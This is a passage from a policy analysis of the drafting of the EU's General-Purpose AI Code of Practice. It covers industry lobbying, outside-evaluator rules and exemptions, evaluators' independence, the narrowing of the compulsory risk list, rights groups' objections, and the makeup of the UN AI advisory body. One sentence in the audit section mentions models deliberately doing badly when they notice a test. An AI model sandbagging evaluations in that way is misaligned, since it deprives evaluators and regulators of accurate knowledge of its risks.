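This comparison counts against the idea that ties to AI companies made the safety experts unusually weak negotiators. But it is imperfect, because companies seem to have fought harder over copyright, which may have made it easier for the safety experts to hold firm. A nonprofit worker who followed the drafting told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry's resistance to outside testing and risk mitigation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

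### The last four months

The public saw no new text between 11 March and 10 July. After comments closed on 30 March, the chairs worked on the final version in private. The AI Act had set a deadline of 2 May, but the AI Office told participants to expect the text before August.

A few leading American companies may have seen the latest version of the Code before others did. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote on 30 June that the Commission had met bilaterally with these companies and given them exclusive access to it. Paul Nemitz had been a director at the Commission until that year, and Amin Oueslati worked on European AI policy at The Future Society, a nonprofit, so both were well placed to hear about it. But they were writing an opinion piece and did not say how they knew.

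The American government also pressured the Commission. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that European regulation could "kill" AI, and the Trump administration threatened tariffs on governments that taxed or fined American technology companies. In April, the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter criticising the Code as too burdensome. Corporate Europe Observatory, citing Bloomberg, reported that the US government had also pushed to pause implementation of the AI Act.

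The letter can't have caused the removal of the performance indicators or the weaker copyright wording in the third draft, because both came before it. It could have contributed to the loss of the whistleblower commitment and the duty to check datasets. The Commission also had its own reasons to soften the text. At the February summit in Paris, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had already promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden".

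Industry's reactions suggest that the text moved closer to what companies wanted. In March, companies still had serious concerns about the third draft (Kroet, 2025, *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code*). Twelve digital industry associations soon called the draft "encouraging" but insufficient (Agence Europe, *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*). In July, the software industry group BSA (2025) welcomed the final version's flexibility and better protection of trade secrets. The German digital association Bitkom said the final version was simpler than the early drafts and closer to the law, but still expected a lot of paperwork (*EU stellt hohe Anforderungen an KI-Anbieter*, 2025).

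Critics of the companies saw the same shift and objected to it. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported that seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act told Virkkunen they were alarmed by the third draft, in which assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "suddenly entirely voluntary". The civil society group CAIDP, which took part in three of the working groups, said the draft moved further from the spirit of the Act.

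### Did the power to refuse decide the outcome?

Companies that had failed to persuade the drafters could still refuse to sign.

| Decision | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and others |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Refused | Meta |

Meta announced in February, a month before the third draft, that it would not sign the Code. It confirmed its refusal on 18 July, the day Microsoft's president said that Microsoft would probably sign (Foo, *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines*, 2025). Google announced on 30 July that it would sign, but it warned about copyright, trade secrets and slow approvals (Bloomberg Law, *Google to Sign EU AI Code, Warns of Competitiveness Risks*, 2025).

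Nemitz and Oueslati argued that companies could weaken the Code because the Commission wanted their signatures. A civil society participant made the same point to Corporate Europe Observatory, predicting that the Code would be "a joke" if the companies didn't sign. On this view, it hardly mattered who drafted the Code, because a lawyer with no ties to AI companies would have had to produce something Google could accept, just as a safety expert with many ties would.

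The companies' threat not to sign explains the copyright chapter better than the drafters' backgrounds do. But the threat had limits, because the AI Act binds companies whether or not they sign. Nemitz and Oueslati pointed out that the Commission could also have made the Code generally valid in the EU without any signatures. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) explains that the Code is only meant to help until other bodies finish the technical standards. A company could therefore decline to sign and wait for something better, but it would have to comply with the Act in the meantime. The threat was powerful mainly because the Commission wanted the signatures so much.

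The companies did not always carry out their threats. Google had cast doubt on its participation but signed with several of its objections unresolved. Despite the concessions, Meta did not sign, and xAI rejected the copyright chapter even after the drafters had softened it.

The power to refuse also can't explain how the Code began. The first draft, which appeared about six weeks after work started, already required a "Safety and Security Framework" and suggested tying safeguards to capabilities, as METR's template did. The drafters listed the Seoul commitments and existing best practice among their sources, as one would expect if they shared the companies' basic approach before the bargaining started. Neither Google nor Microsoft asked the drafters to drop the framework in any of their papers in the German register, and in the joint paper the companies relied on it to argue against further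 checks.

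## Did evaluators write demand for their own services?

The EU Code requires companies to bring in outside testers for many of their most capable models. The charge is that organisations that test models helped write texts that require such tests, and so created work for themselves. This is true only if evaluators influenced the wording and gained money or something else they wanted from it.

### Which evaluators did what

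| Organisation | Wrote | Advised or supplied ideas | Took part or commented |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | No known text | Partner of the UK Taskforce; source of the safety-framework idea | EU Code |
| Apollo Research | 2026 Safety Report, through staff among its writers | Partner of the UK Taskforce | Not known |
| RAND | No known text | Partner of the UK Taskforce | EU Code; reviewed the 2026 Safety Report |
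| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing in its own name, but two of the EU Code's vice-chairs had helped to build it | Shares the Safety Report's secretariat | Not known |

Apollo is the only nonprofit in the table whose staff are known to have helped write one of the texts, the Safety Report. That report recommends no policies, so they could at most have made the case for testing look stronger. The charge therefore depends mainly on the EU Code.

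The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* put the clause on outside testing among its rules on companies' internal governance. Marietje Schaake led the working group for that part, with Markus Anderljung of GovAI and Anka Reuel, whom Campos described as a doctoral researcher at Stanford. None of them is known to have worked for an evaluation nonprofit. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* added that the AI Office had chosen the drafters partly for their "absence of financial interests", which would presumably have excluded the head of a firm that sells tests.

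The strict version of the charge fails for the EU Code, because METR was one of about 1,000 participants and had no power over the wording. A weaker version is more plausible. The drafters knew the evaluators and valued their work, so they may have written it into the Code without anyone asking them to.

### From "sufficient" testing to a list of exemptions

| Version | When a company needs outside testing before release | How it can avoid it |
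|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | For every model with systemic risk: "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" | No stated exemption |
| Second draft, December 2024 | For any risk where it can't show that the model is no riskier than those already on the EU market, or where it lacks the expertise to judge | Searches in good faith and finds no qualified assessor |
| Third draft, March 2025 | By default | Shows that the model "can be deemed sufficiently safe" |
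| Final Code, July 2025 | By default, for each risk separately | Shows that the model is "similarly safe or safer", or finds no qualified evaluator |

The first draft had a guiding principle called "Support and growth of the AI safety ecosystem", which seems to support the charge because METR and Apollo are part of that ecosystem. But the drafters explained the principle as sharing tools and good practice, and as helping civil society, universities and governments to contribute. By the third draft they had replaced "AI safety" with the broader "safe, human centric and trustworthy AI".

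The drafters also knew that few organisations could do the work. In the first draft they asked participants who would count as an appropriate evaluator, how the Code could allow for "the current immaturity of the industry", and when outside testing might be unnecessary or even counterproductive. Drafters who wanted to guarantee evaluators an income would have had little reason to ask the last question.

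The legal basis for external audits was weak. The Decoder pointed out that the AI Act did not provide for them. The Act requires companies to evaluate their models, but recital 114, an explanatory passage, allows the testing to be internal or external.

The drafters added the exemptions in the second draft and explained that the pressure had come from companies, which objected that there were too few evaluators, that the work would be onerous, and that compulsory assessment could become a system of approval before release. Other participants wanted mandatory testing. The drafters limited the duty to certain cases and made clear that companies could reject an assessor's recommendations if they recorded the disagreement in their report to the AI Office.

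Observers read the third draft differently. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) summarised it as narrowing third-party evaluations and allowing a grace period until November 2025. The Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed the draft because it made it harder for companies to exclude themselves from outside assessment. Industry seems to have agreed with the institute that the duty still had force. Euronews quoted Boniface de Champris, a policy manager at the lobby group CCIA, calling the assessments "burdensome". It also quoted Elias Papadopoulos of DOT Europe, another lobby group, complaining that mandatory assessment both before and after release had "unfortunately" survived.

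Microsoft wanted outside assessment to be voluntary. In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, it argued that there were few expert assessors, the science was young, and nobody had established criteria for judging whether an outside test was valid. Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025) shows that Microsoft sent this paper to the German economy ministry on 8 April 2025.

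Microsoft wanted the Code to encourage outside assessment only if a model posed additional risks, its developer lacked the expertise to assess them, and the developer could find a qualified assessor. The second draft had required outside assessment if either of the first two conditions was met. Under Microsoft's version, a large company with a capable safety team would almost never have needed an outside assessor, however dangerous its new model was.

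In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (2025), Lisa Soder of the think tank interface and Amin Oueslati of The Future Society argued instead for outside assessment by default, with an exemption only for companies that had searched for four weeks and found nobody qualified. They noted that EU law already requires outside checks on syringes and boilers, and yearly external audits of the largest online platforms.

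They were also open about wanting to create demand. They wrote that a firm rule would give new evaluation organisations "the necessary certainty" to enter the market, and they wanted governments to support that market with grants and competitions. Their main argument was that European start-ups building products on a large American model can't make its developer prove that the model is safe, whereas a carmaker can usually demand certificates from its suppliers. By this argument, the rule would benefit both evaluators and the firms that rely on their findings.

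In June, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI model providers see revised EU code of practice* that companies had seen a revised text that still included outside evaluators and set conditions for using internal teams instead. The final chapter, which the Future of Life Institute hosts online, did the same.

Microsoft lost on the main point. The final clause is stricter than the second draft in one way, because a company can no longer avoid outside testing by showing that a rival already sells something equally risky. It may compare its model only with one it knows in detail, usually its own. Soder and Oueslati did not get everything they wanted either, since the exemption for similarly safe models stayed. The final Code's example of a proper search, a public call lasting 20 business days (four weeks), matches their proposal, but the drafters could easily have chosen that period independently.

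### The final clause applied to one company

Suppose a company that has signed the Code released model A in spring 2025 and now wants to release a stronger model, B. For each of the Code's four compulsory risks (weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation), the company must check whether it needs an outside evaluator.

The company first looks for a "safe reference model". Model A can serve as one because it was on the market before the Code came out, the company knows how it works, and nothing suggests that its risks are unacceptable. Model A qualifies even if no outsider ever tested it.

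B counts as similarly safe on a given risk only if all of these are true:

- the company foresees no materially different way in which B could cause the harm
- B scores no higher than A, within a negligible margin, on quick tests of both general ability and abilities relevant to the risk
- no other known difference between the models would materially increase the risk.

The company may ignore small gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk. But B is much better than A at almost everything, so it fails the condition on test scores for all four risks, even if it knows no more about biology than A did. The company therefore needs outside evaluators for all four.

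The company publishes a call for evaluators and leaves it open for 20 business days. Qualified testers apply to assess the risks of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but nobody suitable applies to assess manipulation. The company may then assess manipulation without outside testers. It must treat the missing outside test as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the gap in its report to the AI Office. If the uncertainty is too great, it can't release B.

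A few months later, the company makes two more models from B. B-mini is cheaper and worse at everything. B-bio got extra training for drug research, which makes it much better at biology but barely affects its general scores. B can now serve as the reference model because it has gone through the full assessment and the AI Office has its report.

| Model | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control | Manipulation |
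|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Outside evaluator | Outside evaluator | Outside evaluator | Company alone, as it found nobody |
| B-mini | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| B-bio | Outside evaluator | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

If B later loses its status as a safe reference model, perhaps after a serious incident, the company has six months to find another reference for its exempt models or do the work it skipped.

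The company makes these comparisons itself, and the AI Office normally sees the reasoning only when the model is released. It also seems that a company could avoid outside tests by improving its models in small steps, with each one qualifying as similarly safe to the last and becoming the reference for the next. The Code requires a safety margin in the comparison, and the company must have no other reason to think the risk has grown, but both conditions depend heavily on the company's judgement.

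The "none found" exemption has a similar problem because the company writes the call for evaluators. If the call offers little time or very restrictive terms, good evaluators may not apply. The Code specifies what evaluators need, including computing power, engineering support and, for most tests, at least 20 business days, but the AI Office would have to notice that a call had offered less.

The example also suggests that the Code creates a fairly small market. The drafters expected 5 to 15 companies to fall under the safety chapter. If ten companies each released two much stronger models a year and needed outsiders for all four risks, there would be 80 assessments a year, and one evaluator could do several together. This could keep a few specialist organisations busy, but it is tiny compared with the $276 billion a year that Soder and Oueslati cited for the global AI assurance market by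 2030.

### Money, access and work after the Code

METR is funded by donations and has said that it accepts no payment from AI companies for evaluating their models, though it has used free access and computing credits from them. A legal duty to hire evaluators would therefore not directly raise its income. Commercial testers such as Faculty and Advai, which both worked with the UK Taskforce, depend on paying customers and could benefit more directly.

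The Code doesn't set a fee or require companies to pay their evaluators. It requires an "independent external" evaluator to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. An evaluator could probably accept a small fee under that rule but not get most of its income from a single lab. The drafters set no percentage, so evaluators and companies have to guess where the limit is.

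This definition favours nonprofits with donors over start-ups with only one or two large clients. That gives METR some advantage over commercial competitors, but most people would want an independence rule to work this way. The definition covers dependence on the company and its subsidiaries or associates, but probably not a grant from a foundation whose donor owns shares in the company.

Access matters more than fees to an organisation like METR, which can't do its work without it. The final Code considerably strengthens the weak bargaining position that Siméon Campos described:

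- Before release, evaluators get the access, information, time and other resources they need to do the tests properly.
- After release, an "adequate number" of evaluators get free access to the most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They can also see the model's written reasoning, where it exists.
- The company can't train its models on their tests without permission.
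- It can't retaliate against those who test a released model, provided they follow rules on matters such as user data and public safety.
- It can't normally delay publication of their findings about a released model by more than 30 business days.

The second draft suggested a 60-day wait before publication, so the final text is better for evaluators on this point. But companies still choose the evaluators and write the selection criteria, and the exemption for similarly safe models applies after release too. An evaluator who has annoyed a company may find it harder to be chosen again, even if the company never openly retaliates.

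These terms are the best evidence that evaluators benefited from the Code. They also benefit everyone else, because a test is of little use to the public if the model's safeguards are on and the tester can't publish the result. The interests of evaluators and the public diverge mainly over how many tests to require and who may run them. The Code gave evaluators less than they could have hoped for on both questions. It exempts many models, and it has no closed list of approved testers to protect established ones from newcomers.

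In August 2025 METR also used the Code to publish *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a model document that companies can copy or adapt. It had already made a version based on the Code's third draft. METR put the document in the public domain, so it earns nothing when a company uses it.

But some of the sample rules would increase the need for organisations like METR. One would require both a governance board and a third-party organisation to approve a company's safety case before staff could use a model with advanced AI research skills. The Code has no such requirement. A model meets METR's sample threshold for those skills if it succeeds half the time on projects that take human experts at least eight hours. METR is well known for measuring AI ability this way. A company that adopted the threshold would need METR's kind of test, though not necessarily METR itself.

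METR said that the document did not necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework, and that companies should feel free to choose other thresholds. It is also natural for METR to use the measure it knows best. Still, this example supports the charge better than anything in the Code, because METR wrote the text itself.

It is much harder to say whether evaluators gained work. METR had evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 by August 2025, the month the duties began to apply. But it had tested OpenAI's models since before the Bletchley summit, so the Code didn't start that relationship. Apollo Research had also tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before the Code existed.

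The companies' full reports to the AI Office would show who tested what, but the Code requires companies to publish only summaries, and only where that helps to assess or reduce risk. The AI Office could settle the matter without revealing secrets by publishing how many models had outside evaluators, how many of those evaluators were nonprofits, firms or government bodies, and how often companies said they had found no evaluator.

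### What financial audit got right and wrong

The evaluators' best defence is that rules on testing models need input from people who know how to do it. A lawyer could write that companies must give testers "adequate access", but it takes experience to know that a tester may need the version without safeguards, or that a model might deliberately do badly when it notices a test. Without evaluators, the drafters would probably have written a rule that companies could satisfy with a superficial check.

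Accountants once used the same argument. In the United States, their own professional body wrote the standards for auditing public companies until a series of scandals, including the collapse of Enron in 2001. Congress then created a separate regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to write the standards and inspect the audit firms. Exactly two of its five members must be accountants or former accountants, and no member may take money from an audit firm, apart from fixed payments such as a pension.

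This arrangement uses practitioners' expertise without giving them a majority. The EU Code came closer to it than critics might expect, since evaluators commented on the draft but other people wrote it. However, the Code has no equivalent of the inspections. The only regular checks on an AI evaluator's competence come from the company that selects it and, indirectly, from the AI Office, which reads the results.

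Soder and Oueslati used Enron and the German payments company Wirecard to argue against relying on internal testing, but both companies had outside auditors. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron in 2000 and another $27 million for other services, and EY approved Wirecard's accounts for years. These cases show that outside checks can fail when the checker depends on the client, so they support strict independence rules at least as much as mandatory testing.

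American law now bars auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. AI evaluation has no comparable rule, although the same conflict of interest could arise. An organisation that helps a company write its safety framework and then tests the company's models under it may be reluctant to conclude that the framework was poor, even if it takes no fee.

Audit clients still pay their auditors, so the reform dealt with only part of the problem. METR's position is almost the reverse, since it takes no fee for its tests but has helped shape the rules under which companies are tested. The safest arrangement would separate writing the rules, running the tests and paying for them, with the money coming from a levy or a government instead of the company being tested.

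Attempts to set standards for evaluators have begun to address this. The second draft of the Code mentioned a list of assessors recognised by the AI Office, and Soder and Oueslati proposed a full accreditation scheme with checks on competence and independence. The final clause has neither, so it relies mostly on its short definition of independence. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute to promote outside audits of AI companies and help develop auditing standards. A separate organisation is an improvement on evaluators writing their own standards, but once again a former lab employee leads it.

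### When a lab asks for mandatory testing

In the November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law that would make outside testing mandatory and put evaluators inside the leading labs. His proposal makes it harder to say simply that companies oppose such testing.

Some clearly did in 2025, including Microsoft and the unnamed companies behind the joint paper. It is not known whether Anthropic had a part in that paper. Its co-founder Jack Clark had praised third-party testing by government institutes well before the Code, so Amodei's position may not be much of a change.

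Amodei's call also came after Anthropic had signed the EU Code. A company that already has to arrange outside tests for its European releases loses less from a wider law than a rival that doesn't, and may gain if the law makes the rival arrange them too. His call would fit equally well with the argument that leading companies like rules their competitors find more expensive and with a sincere belief that nobody should release such models untested.

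The proposal weakens the argument that the evaluators must have served the public because the companies fought them, since at least one leading company wants more of their work. It also weakens the charge that they acted out of self-interest. A lab's chief executive, British officials, rights groups and European think tanks have all supported the requirement in some form, so the evaluators' self-interest is not needed to explain it.

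The companies' real preferences are more likely to show in the details. The Paris Call, which Anthropic signed that same month, supports outside testing only "where appropriate". Any lab would find it much harder to support a law under which a regulator chose the evaluators, paid them from a levy and let them publish without the company's consent.

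## Which harms did the EU Code make companies assess?

The EU Code's drafters cut the list of compulsory risks from six to five and then to four. Outside evaluators test a model only for the risks that the company has identified, so a harm missing from the company's list may get no outside test.

### The list in four versions

| Version | Compulsory risks | Discrimination | Privacy and other fundamental rights | Child sexual abuse material, and intimate images made or shared without consent |
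|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Six: cyber offence, weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, large-scale discrimination | Compulsory | Companies "may identify" them as further risks | An open question for participants |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Five: cyber offence, weapons, manipulation, large-scale discrimination, loss of human oversight | Compulsory | Companies "commit to considering" them | Companies "commit to considering" them |
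| Third draft, March 2025 | Four: cyber offence, weapons, manipulation, loss of control | For "potential consideration" | For "potential consideration" | For "potential consideration" |
| Final Code, July 2025 | The same four | Companies must draw on it when they list possible risks | Companies must draw on them when they list possible risks | Companies must draw on them when they list possible risks |

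("Weapons" here means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones.)

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* kept automated AI research but moved it under loss of human oversight, and the final Code covers it under loss of control. Discrimination is therefore the only one of the original six risks that the drafters removed from the compulsory list.

The list of risks that companies had to assess never included privacy or child sexual abuse material, though in the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* the drafters asked participants how it should treat AI-generated abuse material. The drafts did change how seriously a company had to consider these harms. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* required a company to add another risk to its assessment only if the company itself judged that the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific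 to the model's most advanced capabilities. Critics called these risks "optional", which slightly overstates the wording but is about right in practice.

The third draft also required companies to define risk levels, including an unacceptable level, for only the four compulsory risks. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) pointed out this change in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*. Two of them were taking part in the drafting, and Laura Caroli had worked on the AI Act as an adviser in the European Parliament.

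The drafters may not have chosen the first six risks on their own. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest*, which invited people to take part, said the working group would develop the list from the office's own proposal. In the second draft, the AI Office added a note that the list might belong in its guidelines instead of the Code.

### Who wanted discrimination off the list?

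Corporate Europe Observatory found that Google and Microsoft used identical wording to argue that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should be among the optional risks. The wording probably comes from the companies' joint paper. The third draft of the Code listed the risk as optional.

It does not explain why the drafters agreed. They had asked about the list in their feedback form. In the second draft, two months before the companies' papers reached German ministries, they had also already given "specific to high-impact capabilities" as one of the considerations behind the list. The same draft described discrimination as a risk from a model's "propensities", meaning its tendencies, but tied cyber offence and manipulation to capabilities. If the drafters applied the capabilities criterion strictly, discrimination was the item most likely to fail it.

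METR's template starts from dangerous abilities. Discrimination takes no special ability, and even weak models discriminate, so experts who had learned to think about risk in this way could have cut discrimination from the harms to be assessed without any company asking them to.

This would also explain why the drafters kept harmful manipulation on the list despite Microsoft's later objection. Manipulation is a capability, so it fits the experts' way of sorting risks. (It may also have been easier to keep because members of the European Parliament were by then complaining about the loss of protections for democracy.)

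The nine safety experts still held this view after negotiations ended. In a statement hosted by the Future of Life Institute and published with the final text, they asked the Commission to say clearly that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". They mainly wanted to keep the number of regulated companies small, but this reading also keeps the list of risks short.

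The third draft's removal of three practical considerations is harder to explain by principle. These were whether major international frameworks recognised a risk, whether a model's developer could assess it, and whether anyone had already shown how. Discrimination does well on all three, and the same draft downgraded it. The drafters explained that the deleted considerations might change over time and depend on the company. The remaining considerations, such as speed, irreversibility and the power of a few people to cause great harm, fit weapons and cyberattacks better than discrimination.

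It is less clear what safety groups outside the drafting team wanted. Campos praised the Code's catalogues of dangerous capabilities and propensities, which include discriminatory bias, as the best he had seen. But he spoke after the list was final, so his talk doesn't show what SaferAI asked for during the drafting. Safety groups' comments on the second draft would be much better evidence, particularly if the groups discussed discrimination before Google and Microsoft did.

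Companies also disagreed about which risks to list. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, complained that the first draft gave too much space to "remote and speculative risks" and followed definitions from some large developers. It objected again to the four risks in the third draft, which it thought would shut out smaller developers and researchers. It saw the risks that stayed on the list as a sign of the large labs' influence.

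Most likely, the drafters were already leaning towards a shorter list for reasons they shared with the labs, and the companies' request made it easier to drop discrimination from it. This supports the argument from shared ideas better than the argument from money.

### Were the drafters' reasons good ones?

The legal dispute is about one sentence of the AI Act, which defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that significantly affects the EU market because of the models' reach or because of harm to, among other things, public health, safety or fundamental rights. The drafters relied on the first part of this definition. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), an analysis by the Center for Democracy and Technology's European office, relied on the rest and on a recital that gives harmful bias and discrimination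 as examples.

The words "specific to" in the definition must exclude some risks, but because the definition also mentions fundamental rights, it can hardly exclude risks to those rights altogether. A reading consistent with both would cover discrimination that gets worse as models become more capable. CDT cited research in which larger models understood African-American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. If that holds for today's models, at least some discrimination meets even the drafters' strict test.

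The drafters also wrote that they took the omitted risks seriously but thought other parts of the AI Act, or other EU laws, dealt with them better. CDT's reply to this is strong:

- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- The Digital Markets Act contains no duty to assess risks to fundamental rights.
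- The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply mostly to firms that build products on a model, and such a firm has to manage only the risks that it can reasonably reduce through its own design or technical information.

A recruitment company that buys access to a biased model may be unable to remove the bias, so neither set of rules could end up addressing the problem. The same is true of abuse material in training data. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues noted that outside researchers found such material in the well-known LAION-5B dataset only because the dataset was open. For most commercial models, only the developer can inspect the training data. CDT accepted that data protection law covers some of the privacy risks, although how that law applies to AI models was still unsettled.

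An explainer on the drafters' website gave a third reason. According to the open letter that rights groups sent in response, the drafters wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by using a safety framework that many companies already had. The signatories objected that all but one of the frameworks cited in the explainer failed to meaningfully address human rights and child abuse material. Because the drafters used the companies' frameworks as a template, they also started with the harms the companies had chosen to cover.

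Bengio's role in the Code was hard to square with his role as chair of the first International AI Safety Report. The report treated bias, privacy violations and abuse material as established harms from general-purpose AI. Two months later, the third draft of the Code left all three off the list of harms companies had to assess. The two texts don't strictly contradict each other, since a scientific report can describe harms that a law doesn't cover. But critics could fairly ask why the drafters left these harms out when they had taken so much else from international work on AI safety.

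### Who could take part

The AI Office set different entry conditions for different kinds of participant. Academics, independent experts and "related organisations with relevant expertise" needed no presence in the EU, but they had to show expertise in at least one of the working groups' subjects, for example through publications or research projects. Civil society groups and organisations of copyright owners needed an establishment or physical presence in the EU, a legitimate interest in the Code, and evidence that they represented the people it would affect. All organisations also had to be on the EU's transparency register.

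The office reasoned that the Code would affect civil society groups only if they were present in the EU, while experts took part to contribute knowledge. The distinction is coherent, but it favoured organisations with technical publications over those with members. METR, in California, could apply as an expert based on its research. An association of data workers in Nairobi could not join as a civil society group without an EU presence, even if its members had labelled data for the models the Code covers.

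The rule disadvantaged people whose knowledge came from experience and who had no EU office or published research. It did not favour people simply for worrying about catastrophe. David Evan Harris of the University of California, Berkeley, took part and became one of the third draft's public critics. A rights organisation with a research record could also have applied as an expert body.

Corporate Europe Observatory reported more than 1,000 expressions of interest and nearly 400 participating organisations, but named no rights group that the AI Office had rejected. Many applicants were individuals, so the difference between those figures is not the number of refusals. Participants had trouble finding out who else was there. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of individual participants but did not get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen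 and looked them up later. A list of applicants and decisions, sorted by category, would show whether the rules kept rights groups out. The companies' separate workshops were probably the greater disadvantage for the groups that did get in.

### A letter, a walkout and a decision to stay

In late March 2025, 16 organisations and individuals wrote to Henna Virkkunen about the third draft of the Code. Their letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), asked her to restore risks to fundamental rights, child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images to the main list of systemic risks. The signatories feared that the chairs were "under huge pressure to minimise the Code" so that more companies would sign.

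Most of these signatories were taking part in the process and could argue about particular clauses, unlike the groups that had written to Rishi Sunak before Bletchley. They included Article 19, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the children's rights organisation 5Rights Foundation. The Future Society and Pour Demain, which work mainly on the governance of advanced AI, also signed. METR, Apollo Research, GovAI and SaferAI did not, though that is not evidence that they disagreed.

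Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, announced on 2 April that it was withdrawing from negotiations on the Code. It cited the technology industry's "overwhelming influence" and the lack of safeguards for the right to information, according to Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European 'AI Code of Practice' negotiations*. Its director, Thibaut Bruttin, told Eunews that the Code had no concrete provision against the dangers AI poses to reliable information. Comments on the third draft had closed three days earlier, so the group gave up little formal influence by leaving then.

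Article 19 stayed and criticised the draft in public. Its representative, Dinah van der Geest, said the companies would decide which risks were "foreseeable". An unnamed civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that groups that stayed helped to legitimise the result, but that the minimum standards might fall further if they left.

Rights groups and safety groups often took the same side against the companies. Both wanted outside testing, and CDT praised its inclusion in the third draft. People from both kinds of group also criticised the companies' privileged access. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, said the Commission's friendliness to business was disproportionately benefiting Big Tech.

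CDT also liked the requirement that companies define an unacceptable level of risk, because it made them set red lines. It wanted companies to use this tool, which came from the safety experts, for discrimination and privacy as well. The dispute between rights groups and the drafters was therefore narrower than the debate around Bletchley suggests. They largely agreed on how companies should manage a serious risk, but disagreed about which risks counted as serious.

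### What rights gained in the final text

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) did not return discrimination to the compulsory list, but it strengthened companies' duty to look for risks outside that list. Companies must now list possible systemic risks of five types, which ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives as risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. The Code gives examples that companies "will draw upon", including discrimination, privacy, child abuse material and freedom of expression and information.

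The drafters also expanded the possible sources of risk to include capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights." They added disregard for fundamental rights as a form of misalignment, much as the 2023 British discussion paper had treated discrimination.

Suppose a company finds that its new model rates job applicants lower when they write in a minority dialect. When the company lists possible risks, it must consider discrimination and any relevant information from the AI Office or the EU's scientific panel. It then asks whether the risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through products built on the model. The Code calls these three characteristics essential.

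If the prejudice grows as models improve, the company will struggle to rule it out. It must then work out how the harm could happen, test the model, decide whether the risk is acceptable and normally bring in outside evaluators. If older models were just as prejudiced, the company can argue that the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities and skip these steps. But it must analyse the risk of biological weapons for every model the chapter covers.

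These additions followed the March letters from rights groups and from the AI Act's negotiators, who had told Virkkunen of their "great concern". The timing suggests the pressure had some effect, though the lawmakers got less than they asked for. When the final text appeared, Brando Benifei emphasised the concessions companies had won.

At least one rights group thought the text had improved. WITNESS (2025), which helps people use video to defend human rights, had said that the third draft weakened crucial safeguards "to no clear purpose". In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, the group called the final version a significant step towards embedding fundamental rights in the governance of these models, but still objected to the closed-door process with industry.

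## Did the UN's differently chosen advisory body write a different text?

The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI offers a rough test of whether other authors would have written different texts, as critics of the Bletchley Declaration and the EU Code tend to assume. Secretary-General António Guterres set up the body in October 2023, days before the Bletchley summit. He picked its members for region, gender and age as well as expertise, and gave them a year to advise on the international governance of AI.

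### Who sat on the body

Governments nominated some candidates, and others answered a public call. Guterres chose 39 people from 33 countries out of more than 2,000 nominations, according to the UN. The UN's human rights office helped run the selection, and the chosen members were 20 women and 19 men, according to the UN project document *Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

The table sorts the members by the main job given in the UN's *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*.

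| Main job | Number | Members |
|---|---|---|
| University or research institute | 15 | Including Wendy Hall (Southampton), Yi Zeng (Chinese Academy of Sciences) and Marietje Schaake (Stanford) |
| Government, parliament or court | 9 | Including Carme Artigas (Spain), Omar Sultan Al Olama (United Arab Emirates) and He Ruimin (Singapore) |
| Technology company | 5 | James Manyika (Google), Natasha Crampton (Microsoft), Mira Murati (OpenAI), Hiroaki Kitano (Sony), Nazneen Rajani (Collinear AI) |
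| Nonprofit or foundation | 5 | Abeba Birhane (Mozilla Foundation), Nighat Dad (Digital Rights Foundation Pakistan), Vilas Dhar (Patrick J. McGovern Foundation), Sharad Sharma (iSPIRT Foundation), Jaan Tallinn (Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk) |
| Other | 5 | Amandeep Singh Gill (the UN's technology envoy), a political risk consultant, a health service executive, a lawyer and an anthropologist |

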